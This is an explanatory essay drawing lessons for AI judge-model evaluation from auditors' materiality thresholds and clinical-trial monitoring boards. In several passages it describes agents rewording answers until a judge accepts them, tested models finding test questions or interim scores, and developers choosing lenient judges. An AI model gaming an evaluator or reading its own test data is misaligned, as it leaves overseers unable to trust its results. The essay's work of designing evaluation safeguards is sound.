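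Human labels can also depend on arbitrary choices. Nearly half of the learner essays in Rao and Callison-Burch's study had an average human mark halfway between two levels. One judge was 0.46 levels too severe when these averages were rounded up, but its severity was almost zero when they were rounded down. Any threshold computed from those labels would therefore depend on the rounding rule.

The assumption that the calibration set is representative is weakest when a system is optimized to pass. Landesberg and Narayan describe a common case in which a developer picks the version of a product that a judge scores highest, and users hate it because the judge rewarded length. The same thing happens when an agent rewords a bad answer until the judge accepts it. Even if the calibration set represented ordinary answers perfectly, the accepted answers now include far more of the judge's mistakes.

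Adding a second judge helps less if it makes the same confident errors as the first. A team can instead label a fresh sample of accepted verdicts on the optimiser's final output. For a 5% error limit, it needs at least 59 labelled verdicts if none is wrong, or 93 if one is. It must choose the sample size beforehand, because labelling more cases until the error bound meets the limit is another way of making repeated attempts.

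## How financial auditors set materiality

When software computes a judge's threshold, people still decide how much error to accept. Financial auditors make that decision themselves when they check a company's accounts. They decide how large an error must be to matter to the people who rely on those accounts, and they call this amount materiality.

The auditor chooses the materiality amount but not what it is for. Under US case law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the total mix of information available. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Comparing Auditors' and Users' Materiality Judgments* points out that auditors therefore have to predict what other people will consider important. That prediction can be wrong, whereas a medical school that sets a pass mark partly decides what the standard is.

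Materiality also differs from audit risk, which is the chance that an auditor approves accounts containing a material error. Materiality is like a pass mark, and audit risk is like the limit on how often a judge's verdicts may be wrong.

### From a percentage to a working threshold

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the auditing rules for US-listed companies and inspects their auditors. Its *Auditing Standard No. 11* (2010), now AS 2105, requires auditors to set materiality as a specific amount when they plan the audit, taking into account the company's earnings and other relevant facts. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 320* (2025), the British version of the international standard, gives the examples of 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1% of revenue or spending for a non-profit organisation. Auditors must record the amount, their reasons for it and any later revision.

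Both standards require lower materiality amounts for items where a small error could influence investors, such as a deal between the company and one of its directors. Both also require a lower working threshold for planning tests, because small errors add up and auditors don't find them all. The PCAOB's term for this threshold is tolerable misstatement, and the international term is performance materiality.

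Suppose a company reports a profit of $100 million. At 5% of profit, materiality is $5 million. Neither standard fixes a percentage for the working threshold, but an auditor who sets it at 75% of materiality would use $3.75 million.

The working threshold determines how much checking the auditor has to do. Suppose the auditor tests $300 million of sales by picking individual dollars at random and examining the invoice each one belongs to. If every invoice is correct, the auditor needs about 3 divided by the tolerated error rate in picks for 95% confidence, as with a judge's verdicts. Here the rate is 3.75/300, or 1.25%, which requires about 240 picks. If materiality were $6 million, the working threshold would be $4.5 million and about 200 picks would be enough. An auditor who works for a fixed fee therefore has a commercial reason to set materiality high.

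### What a higher threshold would hide

Suppose the auditor finds errors that overstate profit by $4.5 million. The PCAOB's *AS 2810* requires this total to include an estimate of the errors in items the auditor didn't test. For example, $200,000 of errors in a random tenth of the invoices counts as about $2 million.

The total is below the $5 million materiality threshold, but it leaves room for only $0.5 million of undiscovered errors. When errors come this close to materiality, the auditor has to reconsider the audit plan. If the risk of a material error is too high, the auditor must test more or have management correct some of the errors. Correcting $2 million of them would leave $2.5 million of known errors and room for $2.5 million of undiscovered ones.

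Raising materiality would be easier. The auditor could decide that this year's profit was unusually low and that $120 million, a more typical figure, is a fairer base.

| | Original ($ million) | Raised ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Profit used as the base | 100 | 120 |
| Materiality (5%) | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Working threshold (75%) | 3.75 | 4.5 |
| Errors found | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Room for undiscovered errors | 0.5 | 1.5 |

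If the accounts contain another $1 million of undiscovered errors, the true total is $5.5 million, which is material under the original threshold but not under the new one. Raising the threshold would also remove a warning sign, because the errors found would no longer exceed the working threshold.

The base is one of the figures the auditor is supposed to check. Without the $4.5 million of errors, profit would be $95.5 million, and the 5% threshold would be $4.775 million instead of $5 million. Overstating profit therefore slightly raises the threshold used to judge whether the overstatement is material.

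Auditors can have legitimate reasons to raise materiality after planning an audit. If the auditor planned with a forecast profit of $80 million and the company earned $100 million, materiality should probably rise from $4 million to $5 million. Under the British standard, auditors may use a typical year's profit when the current year's is exceptional, and they must revise materiality if they learn something that would have led them to choose a different amount at the start. A low profit could qualify, but finding $4.5 million of errors does not by itself show that investors would tolerate larger ones.

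The PCAOB explained in the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2010) that its rule does not let an auditor change the materiality threshold solely because uncorrected errors are close to or above it. The word "solely" leaves a gap, because an auditor who wants a higher threshold can usually find another reason.

Both standards let auditors raise or lower the materiality amount, but they specify extra work only when it falls. The auditor then has to consider whether the tests already done are still enough, and under the PCAOB's rules must also judge the uncorrected errors against the lower amount. If the worry is that auditors will adjust the threshold to suit the result, increases seem to need more scrutiny than decreases. A simple remedy would be to report the errors against both the old and new amounts, so a reviewer can see whether the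 change reversed the verdict.

### Why 5% does not settle the matter

According to FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*, Arthur Levitt, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, complained in 1998 that some companies deliberately recorded errors below a percentage ceiling and then called them immaterial.

The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) describes a company whose errors overstate its net income by 4%. Management and the auditor want to leave the errors uncorrected because no item is misstated by more than 5%. The SEC's staff reject this reasoning. They accept 5% as a starting point, but the auditor must then consider the error's effects. A small error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit, triggers a bonus for managers, hides an illegal payment or helps the company meet a loan condition.

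In the example, analysts might have expected a profit of $97 million. The reported $100 million beats that but the correct $95.5 million misses it, so the $4.5 million overstatement could well be material even though it is below the threshold. The auditor also has to watch for selective correction. Suppose the accounts also contained errors that understated profit by $3 million, for a net overstatement of $1.5 million. Management could correct only the understatements, raising the net overstatement to $4.5 million while appearing to cooperate.

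The bulletin lists reasons to treat small errors as material, but no corresponding reasons to excuse large ones. A similar rule would suit a judge model. The model could fail work that reached the pass mark if it gave a specific reason, but it could not pass work that fell short. Rajasekaran's evaluator did the opposite when it excused real faults. The judge's reasons would still need checking, because a model can also invent objections.

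Auditors in the UK and the Netherlands have to disclose their materiality threshold. Christensen, Eilifsen and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when investors see this figure, and their findings suggest that many investors don't understand it well. Disclosure lets outsiders dispute the amount, but managers can also use it to judge how large an error they could try to get away with next year.

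### The limits on an auditor's choice

Auditors set the materiality threshold but not most of the criteria. Separate bodies write the accounting rules, which determine, for instance, when a company may count a sale as revenue, and the auditor checks the accounts against those rules.

Auditors also must not audit their own work. If an accounting firm valued a client's factories and then audited the accounts, it would be checking its own valuation. The ethics code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) treats this as a self-review threat, the danger that accountants will misjudge work that they or their firm did earlier. For listed companies, the code bars audit firms from providing other services that might create this threat.

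US independence rules similarly bar a listed company's auditor from keeping its books, valuing its assets or making management decisions. They also restrict the auditor's investments in the client and require the lead partner to hand over the audit after five years. Auditors must confirm their independence at the start of each audit and again if circumstances change. However, the audited company still pays its auditor, which is a large conflict of interest that the rules leave in place.

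An accountant who took no part in the audit then carries out an engagement quality review. This reviewer examines the team's main judgements, including materiality, and must approve the work before the firm issues its opinion. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* describes a firm that the PCAOB charged with lacking adequate procedures to ensure every audit had such a review.

Outside inspectors check some finished audits. The PCAOB inspects every year the firms that have at least 100 listed clients, inspects smaller firms at least every three years, and must publish a report on each inspection. Regulators can also fault the materiality threshold itself. Hong Kong's AFRC, for example, found that an auditor had not used proper judgement in setting materiality and had mishandled an error in the accounts. Embedded evaluators at AI companies, by contrast, work under agreements with those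 companies.

Inspectors' standards can drift too. PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits they inspected at the four largest firms in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer argues that the auditors are unlikely to have improved so quickly. By then the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, and firms can challenge draft findings in private. Kramer acknowledges that attributing the drop to these conditions is speculative.

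With about 64 inspected audits at each firm, the fall is too large to plausibly be random variation. But inspectors don't choose audits at random, so a change in which ones they picked could also have lowered the rate. The PCAOB could investigate by having current inspectors re-examine some 2023 audits without seeing the original findings.

### Dividing the work inside a company

Before an auditor arrives, companies try to guard against errors by having different people authorise a transaction, record it, hold the money or goods, and check the records. When a company buys equipment, for example, a manager approves the purchase, a bookkeeper records it, someone in the treasury pays, and a fourth person compares the books with the bank statement.

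An employee who did all four jobs could invent a supplier, pay it and hide the payment. Dividing the jobs also catches honest mistakes, because the person comparing the records has no reason to repeat the bookkeeper's typing error. It works less well if employees collude or a senior manager can order them to ignore the rules.

A company with one bookkeeper can't divide the work like this. Instead, the owner can approve new suppliers, receive the bank statements directly and look through the payments each month, or pay an outside accountant to compare the records. These substitutes are weaker, since the owner may be busy or want the profit to look higher. A small audit firm has a similar problem with quality reviews and can bring in a qualified outside reviewer.

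A developer working alone on a chatbot is in much the same position as the bookkeeper, because the same person may write the bot and the rubric, set the threshold and run the test. The developer could get some of the same protection by storing the pass criteria where the bot can't edit them, keeping a dated log of changes and paying someone to regrade a random sample.

### What auditors choose in practice

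US auditors rarely disclose materiality outside the company they are auditing, but they give the figure to PCAOB inspectors. *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments* (Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, 2019) uses these figures to study 4,284 annual audits of 2,150 companies by the eight largest audit firms between 2005 and 2015.

The auditors' materiality thresholds varied substantially around 5% of pre-tax profit, and the auditors also used revenue and assets as a base. Differences in companies' profit, revenue and assets explained about 90% of the variation in the dollar thresholds. Much of this may reflect larger companies getting larger thresholds, so it may not show that auditors agree closely. Two auditors could both set higher thresholds for larger companies and still choose $4 million and $6 million for the same company.

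To compare companies of different sizes, Choudhary and colleagues measured where each materiality threshold fell within a normal range for that client. If the range ran from $3 million to $7 million, a threshold of $6.5 million would be loose. Looser thresholds were associated with fewer hours of work, lower fees and smaller proposed corrections. At the extreme, they were also associated with more restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published.

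This association doesn't prove that loose thresholds caused the errors. Auditors may well choose looser thresholds for clients they consider safe, but that would tend to make restatements rarer at loose thresholds. The more serious limitation is that inspectors pick audits they consider risky, and the pattern may differ in ordinary ones. The study is still good evidence that the choice of threshold matters, at least at the loose end of the range.

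Clients can also press auditors after the threshold is set. Auditors propose corrections, but management decides whether to make them. A correction that management declines is called waived. Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, in *The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments*, found that waivers were linked to incentives to meet earnings targets and to material errors in the accounts. In the following year, auditors of companies with waivers did more work, charged more and proposed larger corrections.

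So the auditors seem to have noticed the risk, but only after approving the accounts. In an exploratory analysis, auditors were also less likely to resign from clients that waived more. This may be because auditors who accept waivers find it easier to keep their clients, but the result doesn't establish that.

Other evidence is more favourable to auditors. In *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) judged audit opinions by whether the company later had to restate its accounts for a material error. By that measure, opinions were highly accurate, with audit risk within a commonly used limit of 5%. The market value lost around the disclosure of such errors was about 25 cents for every $1,000 of average annual market value (2.5 basis points).

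This doesn't contradict the inspectors' findings, because a serious deficiency means the auditor signed without enough evidence, and the accounts may still have been right. But restatements undercount the errors that audits miss, because they include only those that someone discovered and considered material. If auditors and managers took a looser view of materiality, they would restate fewer accounts and the audits would look more accurate.

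Figures from the PCAOB's *Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* (2025) suggest that a new auditor may find errors the old one missed. Major restatements occurred at a rate of about 3% a year between 2005 and 2024. Just under 30% of them followed a change of auditor in the previous year, while 11% of companies changed auditor in an average year. If these averages apply to the same group of companies, the restatement rate was roughly 8% after a change (0.03 × 0.30 / 0.11) and 2.4% otherwise (0.03 × 0.70 / 0.89). Companies in trouble may change auditors more often, so new auditors finding missed errors probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

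### What judge models could borrow

Much of the procedure would work for a judge model. Before testing a support bot on 1,000 conversations, a company could decide to tolerate at most 20 invented policies and set a working threshold of 15. If the judge found 18, the company would check more conversations by hand or repair the bot. It could not raise the limit just because 18 was close to 20. The company could also decide that some errors, such as promising a refund on a large contract, fail the bot even if they happen only once.

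A judge could suggest 20, much as an auditor proposes materiality, but it would have less basis for the choice. Errors in accounts are all amounts of money, so an auditor can add them up and compare the total with profit. A rude reply and an invented refund have no common unit until someone decides how much worse one is than the other.

A second reviewer is also harder to replace with a model. An engagement quality reviewer has a separate career to protect and may have learned the job at another firm. Judge models share many of their mistakes, so approval by two models is weaker evidence than approval by two accountants.

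The largest difference between auditors and AI evaluators is that auditors can be punished for abusing their power. In February 2025, the PCAOB (2025) permanently barred an audit partner and imposed a $10,000 fine for altering records before giving them to inspectors and investigators. Investors can also sue audit firms, and a firm with a bad reputation may lose clients. These risks don't guarantee honest work, but they give auditors a reason to set a threshold they can defend. A judge model has no licence or savings to lose. If its threshold lets a harmful product through, only the people and companies that relied on it can be held to account. One of them should therefore have to approve the threshold by name.

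A judge model doesn't depend on a client's fees, which removes one source of pressure, but a developer can still try five judges and keep the most lenient. A US-listed company has to announce publicly that it has changed its auditor, while a developer who changes judges usually doesn't have to tell anyone. A record of every judge tried, with its pass rate, would make it easier to spot developers who choose a judge for its leniency.

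## How trial monitoring boards apply stopping rules

Large medical trials separate access to interim results from the power to change the criteria, whereas an auditor can still revise the materiality threshold after finding errors in a company's accounts. A data monitoring committee, also called a data and safety monitoring board, sees the results while the trial is running and advises whether it should continue, but it can't change the trial's criteria. The people who could change them normally don't see the results until the trial ends.

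The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) traces trial monitoring boards to a 1967 recommendation by outside advisers to the National Heart Institute. Someone had to watch the accumulating results to protect the patients, and the advisers didn't expect the doctors running a trial to judge those results objectively.

### Who sees the results and who decides

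In a typical trial, a random half of the patients get a new drug and the rest get a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who got which. Sorting the results by treatment "unblinds" them. An interim analysis compares the two groups' unblinded results before the trial ends.

| Task | Who does it | Sees the interim comparison? |
|---|---|---|
| Write the protocol and stopping rule | The sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) and the investigators | No |
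| Decide whether a patient's outcome meets the protocol's definition | The investigators or a separate panel | No |
| Run the interim analysis | An independent statistician | Yes |
| Advise whether to continue | The monitoring committee | Yes |
| Decide whether to continue | The sponsor or a steering committee | Only what it needs to assess the advice |

The FDA wants a trial's monitoring committee to agree on a written charter before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient enrols. The charter sets out when the committee meets, who may attend, who sees each report and what the committee may recommend. The members compare the treatment groups' results in a closed session, with only the statistician also present. Afterwards, the sponsor usually hears only that the committee recommends continuing the trial as designed.

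The monitoring board should have no part in redesigning the trial once it has seen unblinded results. If another trial's findings suggest a change, the sponsor or steering committee should propose it, because they don't know how their own trial is going. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a new outcome measure was a response to the outside findings or to disappointing results in the trial itself.

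The committee's independence has limits. The sponsor usually helps choose the members, pays them and can reject their advice. US regulations require a committee only for certain emergency research done without patients' consent. EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the European edition of the international rules for drug trials, leaves it to the sponsor to consider having one.

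Trials also differ in how secret they keep interim results. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025), a guide to writing trial protocols, cites a review of industry trials approved in Denmark in 1994 and 1995. In a third of them, the protocol gave the sponsor access to the accumulating data. The guide also quotes a recent protocol for a trial of a mosquito repellent in Kenya that gives interim data to the sponsor, the funder and the company SC Johnson. It says protocols should state who will see interim results and who can stop the trial, which at least lets readers notice such arrangements.

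### Why repeated looks need a stricter test

If a drug does nothing, a single test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of finding a difference, which would be a false positive, the trial's counterpart of a false pass. If the committee instead tests the data at five equally spaced points in the trial, each time at the 5% level, and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%.

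Five unrelated tests would raise the chance of a false positive to about 23%, but the looks in a trial overlap. Each look includes the data from all the earlier patients, so a false positive at one look often recurs at the next.

To keep the total at 5%, each look needs a stricter test. The usual measure of the evidence is

z = difference between the groups / standard error of the difference

and a single test at the 5% level requires z to be at least 1.96 in either direction. In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed boundaries that start very high and fall as the data accumulate. For five equally spaced looks, the boundary at look k is

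z_k = 2.04 × √(5/k)

| Look | Share of the data (%) | z needed to stop | Equivalent p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40 | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60 | 2.63 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 80 | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100 | 2.04 | 0.041 |

The p-values add up to about 7%, but the chance that a trial of a useless drug crosses at least one boundary is 5%, because some of these trials would cross more than one.

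Suppose z is 2.5 at the second look. That would be significant in a trial with a single test, but here the trial continues. The same value at the fourth look would be enough to stop the trial. Early differences rest on few patients and often shrink, so it makes sense to set a higher threshold for them. The repeated looks raise the final threshold only slightly, from 1.96 to 2.04.

Another method, from the statistician Stuart Pocock, uses a boundary of about 2.41 at all five looks. It also keeps the total false positive rate at 5% and makes early stopping easier, but a trial that ended with a z of 2.2 would fail. Since both methods control false positives equally well, people have to choose between them by deciding how much an early answer is worth.

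Either set of boundaries holds only for the planned looks. A committee that added three more because the results looked promising would again have more than a 5% chance of a false positive. The Kenyan trial uses a more flexible version, which fixes how much of the permitted risk the trial may use up by each stage. It has one interim analysis, after half the expected events. A p-value below 0.00882 allows the trial to stop because the repellent works, and one above 0.3450 allows it to stop for futility, which means that it has little chance of success. Anything in between means carrying on, and the final test needs a p-value below 0.04668. (These are one-sided values, which count only differences in the repellent's favour.)

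The futility limit is "non-binding", meaning the statisticians calculated the other thresholds as if the trial would continue after crossing it. Continuing past it therefore doesn't increase the risk of a false positive, but ignoring the success limit and stopping at a p-value of 0.03 does.

The FDA notes that monitoring committees usually require less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. This fits the formula in the first section, because wrongly abandoning a safe drug is often less harmful than continuing to give patients a dangerous one.

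Writing a rule down doesn't guarantee that anyone follows it. Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite a systematic review in which the analysis plans in protocols did not match the published analyses for up to half of the studies. Reviewers could at least find these mismatches because they had the protocols to compare with the published analyses.

The international rules allow some changes after unblinding, but only in exceptional circumstances, such as a discrepancy in the data that would make the results unreliable. The sponsor must justify each change and include it in the trial's final report, and a record of edits must show any change to the data. The sponsor also may not have exclusive control of the data, since it could then make changes that nobody else could detect.

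### Numerical limits in CAIRO6

Some stopping rules consist of a few numbers. *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery* (Rovers, Bakkers and colleagues, 2019) describes the plan for CAIRO6, a Dutch trial for people whose bowel cancer has spread to the lining of the abdomen. The standard treatment in the Netherlands is surgery combined with heated chemotherapy in the abdomen. The trial tests whether adding ordinary chemotherapy before and after the operation helps people live longer. Adding chemotherapy might also do harm, because the cancer could grow during the delay or the drugs could leave patients too ill for surgery.

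The monitoring committee, made up of a surgeon, a cancer specialist and a statistician, reviews the results after 80, 160 and 240 patients have finished treatment. The trial stops after the first review if fewer than half of the patients in the chemotherapy group have had the complete operation, or if their rate of major complications is at least 20% higher than the other group's.

The first limit is easy to apply. With 40 patients in the chemotherapy group, the trial would stop if 19 operations were complete and continue if 20 were. But because 40 patients is a small number, the trial would still have about a 7% chance of stopping if the true rate of complete operations were an acceptable 60%. If the true rate were only 40%, it would have about a 13% chance of continuing.

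The limit on complications is less clear, because "20% higher" could mean 20 percentage points or a fifth more. Suppose 12 of 40 patients (30%) in the surgery-only group have major complications. On the first reading, the trial stops if 20 of 40 in the chemotherapy group have them. On the second, it stops at 15. If the true rate were 30% in both groups, the trial would stop by chance about 3% of the time on the first reading and about 30% on the second. The investigators may all have known which one they meant, but a limit set in advance doesn't constrain people if they can choose its meaning later.

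The second and third reviews have no numerical limits, so the monitoring committee has to use its judgement. Even at the first review, it only advises, and the trial's steering committee makes the final decision. The steering committee must send the advice to the ethics committee and report any part it did not follow. This is a useful check because the steering committee can't hide that it overruled the advice.

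The protocol also promises the monitoring committee's members authorship of the trial's papers, which gives them a small interest in the trial's success. The plan would be better without that promise.

### Proof beyond reasonable doubt in RESTART

RESTART, a British trial, gave its committee much more discretion. It enrolled people who had survived a brain haemorrhage while taking drugs to prevent blood clots, and compared starting aspirin or a similar drug with avoiding them. These drugs can prevent heart attacks and some strokes, but doctors feared they would cause another haemorrhage.

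In *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART) after stroke*, Al-Shahi Salman, Dennis and colleagues (2018) set two conditions for the monitoring committee to recommend a change. The committee needed "proof beyond reasonable doubt" that the drugs were clearly right or clearly wrong for all or some of the patients, and the evidence had to be likely to change how doctors treated future patients. They wrote that such proof could not be defined precisely, but suggested that a difference of at least three standard errors in a major outcome might be needed.

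Suppose the two groups are the same size and 40 people have had another haemorrhage. A difference of three standard errors means at least 30 of them were in one group. An ordinary 5% test would require only 27.

The protocol sets no schedule of interim looks, on the grounds that their exact number matters little with a standard as strict as three standard errors. If the drugs made no difference, each look would have about a 0.27% chance of showing a difference that large, so four interim looks would add at most about 1.1 percentage points to the false positive rate. Three standard errors is easier to reach than the first two of O'Brien and Fleming's five boundaries and harder to reach than the last three.

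The second condition can't be reduced to a number. A result might be statistically convincing but come from such unusual patients that most doctors would ignore it. The committee would then have to decide whether another year of data would do more good than an early announcement. Discretion also lets the committee respond to a danger that the protocol doesn't cover.

The disadvantage is that outsiders can't easily tell whether the monitoring committee applied its standard. Advice to stop at 2.7 standard errors could reflect good judgement or a loss of nerve. Outsiders have the same difficulty checking an auditor's judgement about materiality. RESTART limits the harm this can do by withholding the interim results from the steering committee and the central staff unless the monitoring committee recommends a change, so they can't adjust the trial to suit the results.

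### A futility rule that stopped two trials

The drug aducanumab shows what can go wrong when people apply a preset rule and then reopen the question. Biogen tested it in two trials with the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, which together enrolled 3,285 people with early Alzheimer's disease. Each trial compared a low dose, a high dose and a placebo over 18 months. The main outcome was a score from 0 to 18 for how badly the disease affected memory and daily life.

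Biogen's futility rule allowed both trials to stop if each dose in each trial had less than a 20% chance of ending with a significant benefit. This chance, called the conditional power, depends on the results so far and on an assumption about the patients who have yet to finish. Biogen's calculation assumed that the drug's effect on them would match the average effect in the two trials combined.

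The interim analysis used data up to December 2018 from 1,748 people who had been enrolled long enough to complete the 18 months. The estimated chances of success were all below 20%, and Biogen stopped both trials in March 2019. More patients had finished by then, and in October the company announced that EMERGE had succeeded on the fuller data.

| Trial | Worsening on placebo (points) | High dose compared with placebo (points) | p-value |
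|---|---|---|---|
| EMERGE | 1.74 | 0.39 less worsening | 0.012 |
| ENGAGE | 1.56 | 0.03 more worsening | 0.83 |

Patients on the high dose worsened 22% less than those on placebo in one trial and 2% more in the other. The low dose gave no significant benefit in either.

Biogen's explanation was that a 2017 protocol change had raised the dose for people with a certain gene variant. ENGAGE had started slightly earlier, so fewer of its patients received the full dose for long enough. This is plausible, but the company looked for the explanation after seeing the results. Hróbjartsson and colleagues warn against choosing subgroups in this way, and against defining them by anything measured after patients were randomly assigned, including how much of the drug they received. People who manage to take a full course may differ from those who don't.

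In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether EMERGE could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and none said yes. The agency's statistical reviewer also opposed approval. In June 2021 the FDA nevertheless granted the drug accelerated approval. It relied on scans showing that aducanumab removed amyloid plaques, deposits in the brain linked to Alzheimer's, and judged that this was reasonably likely to slow the disease. It required Biogen to run another trial to confirm the benefit.

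Three of the advisers resigned. The FDA had told them that it wasn't using plaque removal as a substitute for evidence of benefit, so they had never voted on the grounds it later used for approval. Other critics doubted that families would notice a difference of 0.39 points out of 18. They also noted that about a third of patients on the high dose had brain swelling visible on scans, though often without symptoms. Congressional investigators later criticised how closely FDA staff had worked with Biogen before the decision. The European regulator's expert committee recommended against approval in December 2021. In 2024 Biogen gave up the drug, citing other priorities, and ended the confirmatory trial before it could show whether the drug helped patients.

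The futility rule worked as Biogen had designed it. Its weakness was the assumption that the drug would have the same effect in both trials, which the interim results already called into question. A committee with the kind of discretion RESTART's had could have advised waiting because the trials' results differed. Biogen could also have calculated each trial's chance of success from that trial's own results, or specified beforehand what to do if the two diverged.

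Biogen was right to analyse the fuller data, since arriving after a cut-off date is no reason to ignore results from hundreds of patients. The problem was giving one trial more weight than the other after seeing which had succeeded. If a drug does nothing, each trial has about a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit from a given dose. The chance that both do is 0.025², or about 0.06%, while the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975², or about 4.9%. Accepting either trial instead of requiring both makes a false positive about 80 times as likely.

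The FDA then changed the criterion as well, from how patients fared to what their scans showed. Reopening a decision is much easier to defend if the criterion stays the same and only the data improve. If the criterion looks wrong, the new one needs new data, and the same is true when developers revise a rubric because of criteria drift. For aducanumab, that meant another trial lasting years, and patients with a fatal disease had good reason not to want to wait.

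### A monitoring board for an AI test

Much of this procedure would suit an AI company testing a model before release. It could write a charter that fixes the test, the pass threshold, the number of times the results will be reviewed, and what happens if they are inconclusive. A few people outside the development team would see the results as they came in and advise on release. The company would still decide, but it would have to tell its board or an outside body whenever it rejected the advice.

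The judge model's role corresponds to that of the panel that decides whether a patient's outcome meets the protocol's definition. The FDA expects this panel not to know which treatment the patient received, and advises against giving its job to the monitoring committee, which has seen how the treatments compare. A judge model should likewise score each output without knowing which system produced it or how close that system is to the threshold, so that a running total can't influence its verdict on a borderline case.

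Access restrictions also have to cover the models being tested. Unlike a drug in a trial, an agent with access to the company's files might find the test questions or the interim scores. Neither the developers nor the tested model should be able to edit the log of changes.

O'Brien and Fleming's boundaries could help a developer who grades outputs from one fixed system in batches and wants to stop as soon as the answer is clear. They don't apply if the developer changes the system after each look at the results, because each new version is like a new drug. The final version then needs to be tested on fresh cases.

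For most AI tests, though, it is simpler to look at the results only once. Committees look early because patients may be suffering from a bad treatment or missing out on a good one. Nobody is harmed if a company waits until a judge has graded all 1,000 simulated conversations. Early looks make more sense when a company tries a new chatbot on real customers.

AI tests are also much cheaper to repeat than trials. A company that disputes a result can often rerun the test on new cases within days, so it has less excuse than Biogen for reinterpreting the old data. But it can also repeat the test until it gets the result it wants, and deleting a failed run is much easier than hiding a trial with 3,000 patients. The charter should therefore require the company to log every run, including abandoned ones.

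Stopping boundaries protect only against errors caused by chance. RESTART counts haemorrhages that doctors have confirmed by scan or autopsy, but an AI judge's scores may all be too high or too low. As with the essay graders, more data won't correct that, so someone has to measure the judge's errors before monitoring starts.

A drug company that rejects its committee's advice must still persuade a regulator before it can sell the drug. Regulators can make questionable decisions, as with aducanumab, but in that case the FDA had the trial data and its advisers objected at a public meeting. Most AI companies can release a model without anyone else's approval. A monitoring board at such a company would need the right to publish its advice, or the company could ignore that advice without outsiders finding out.
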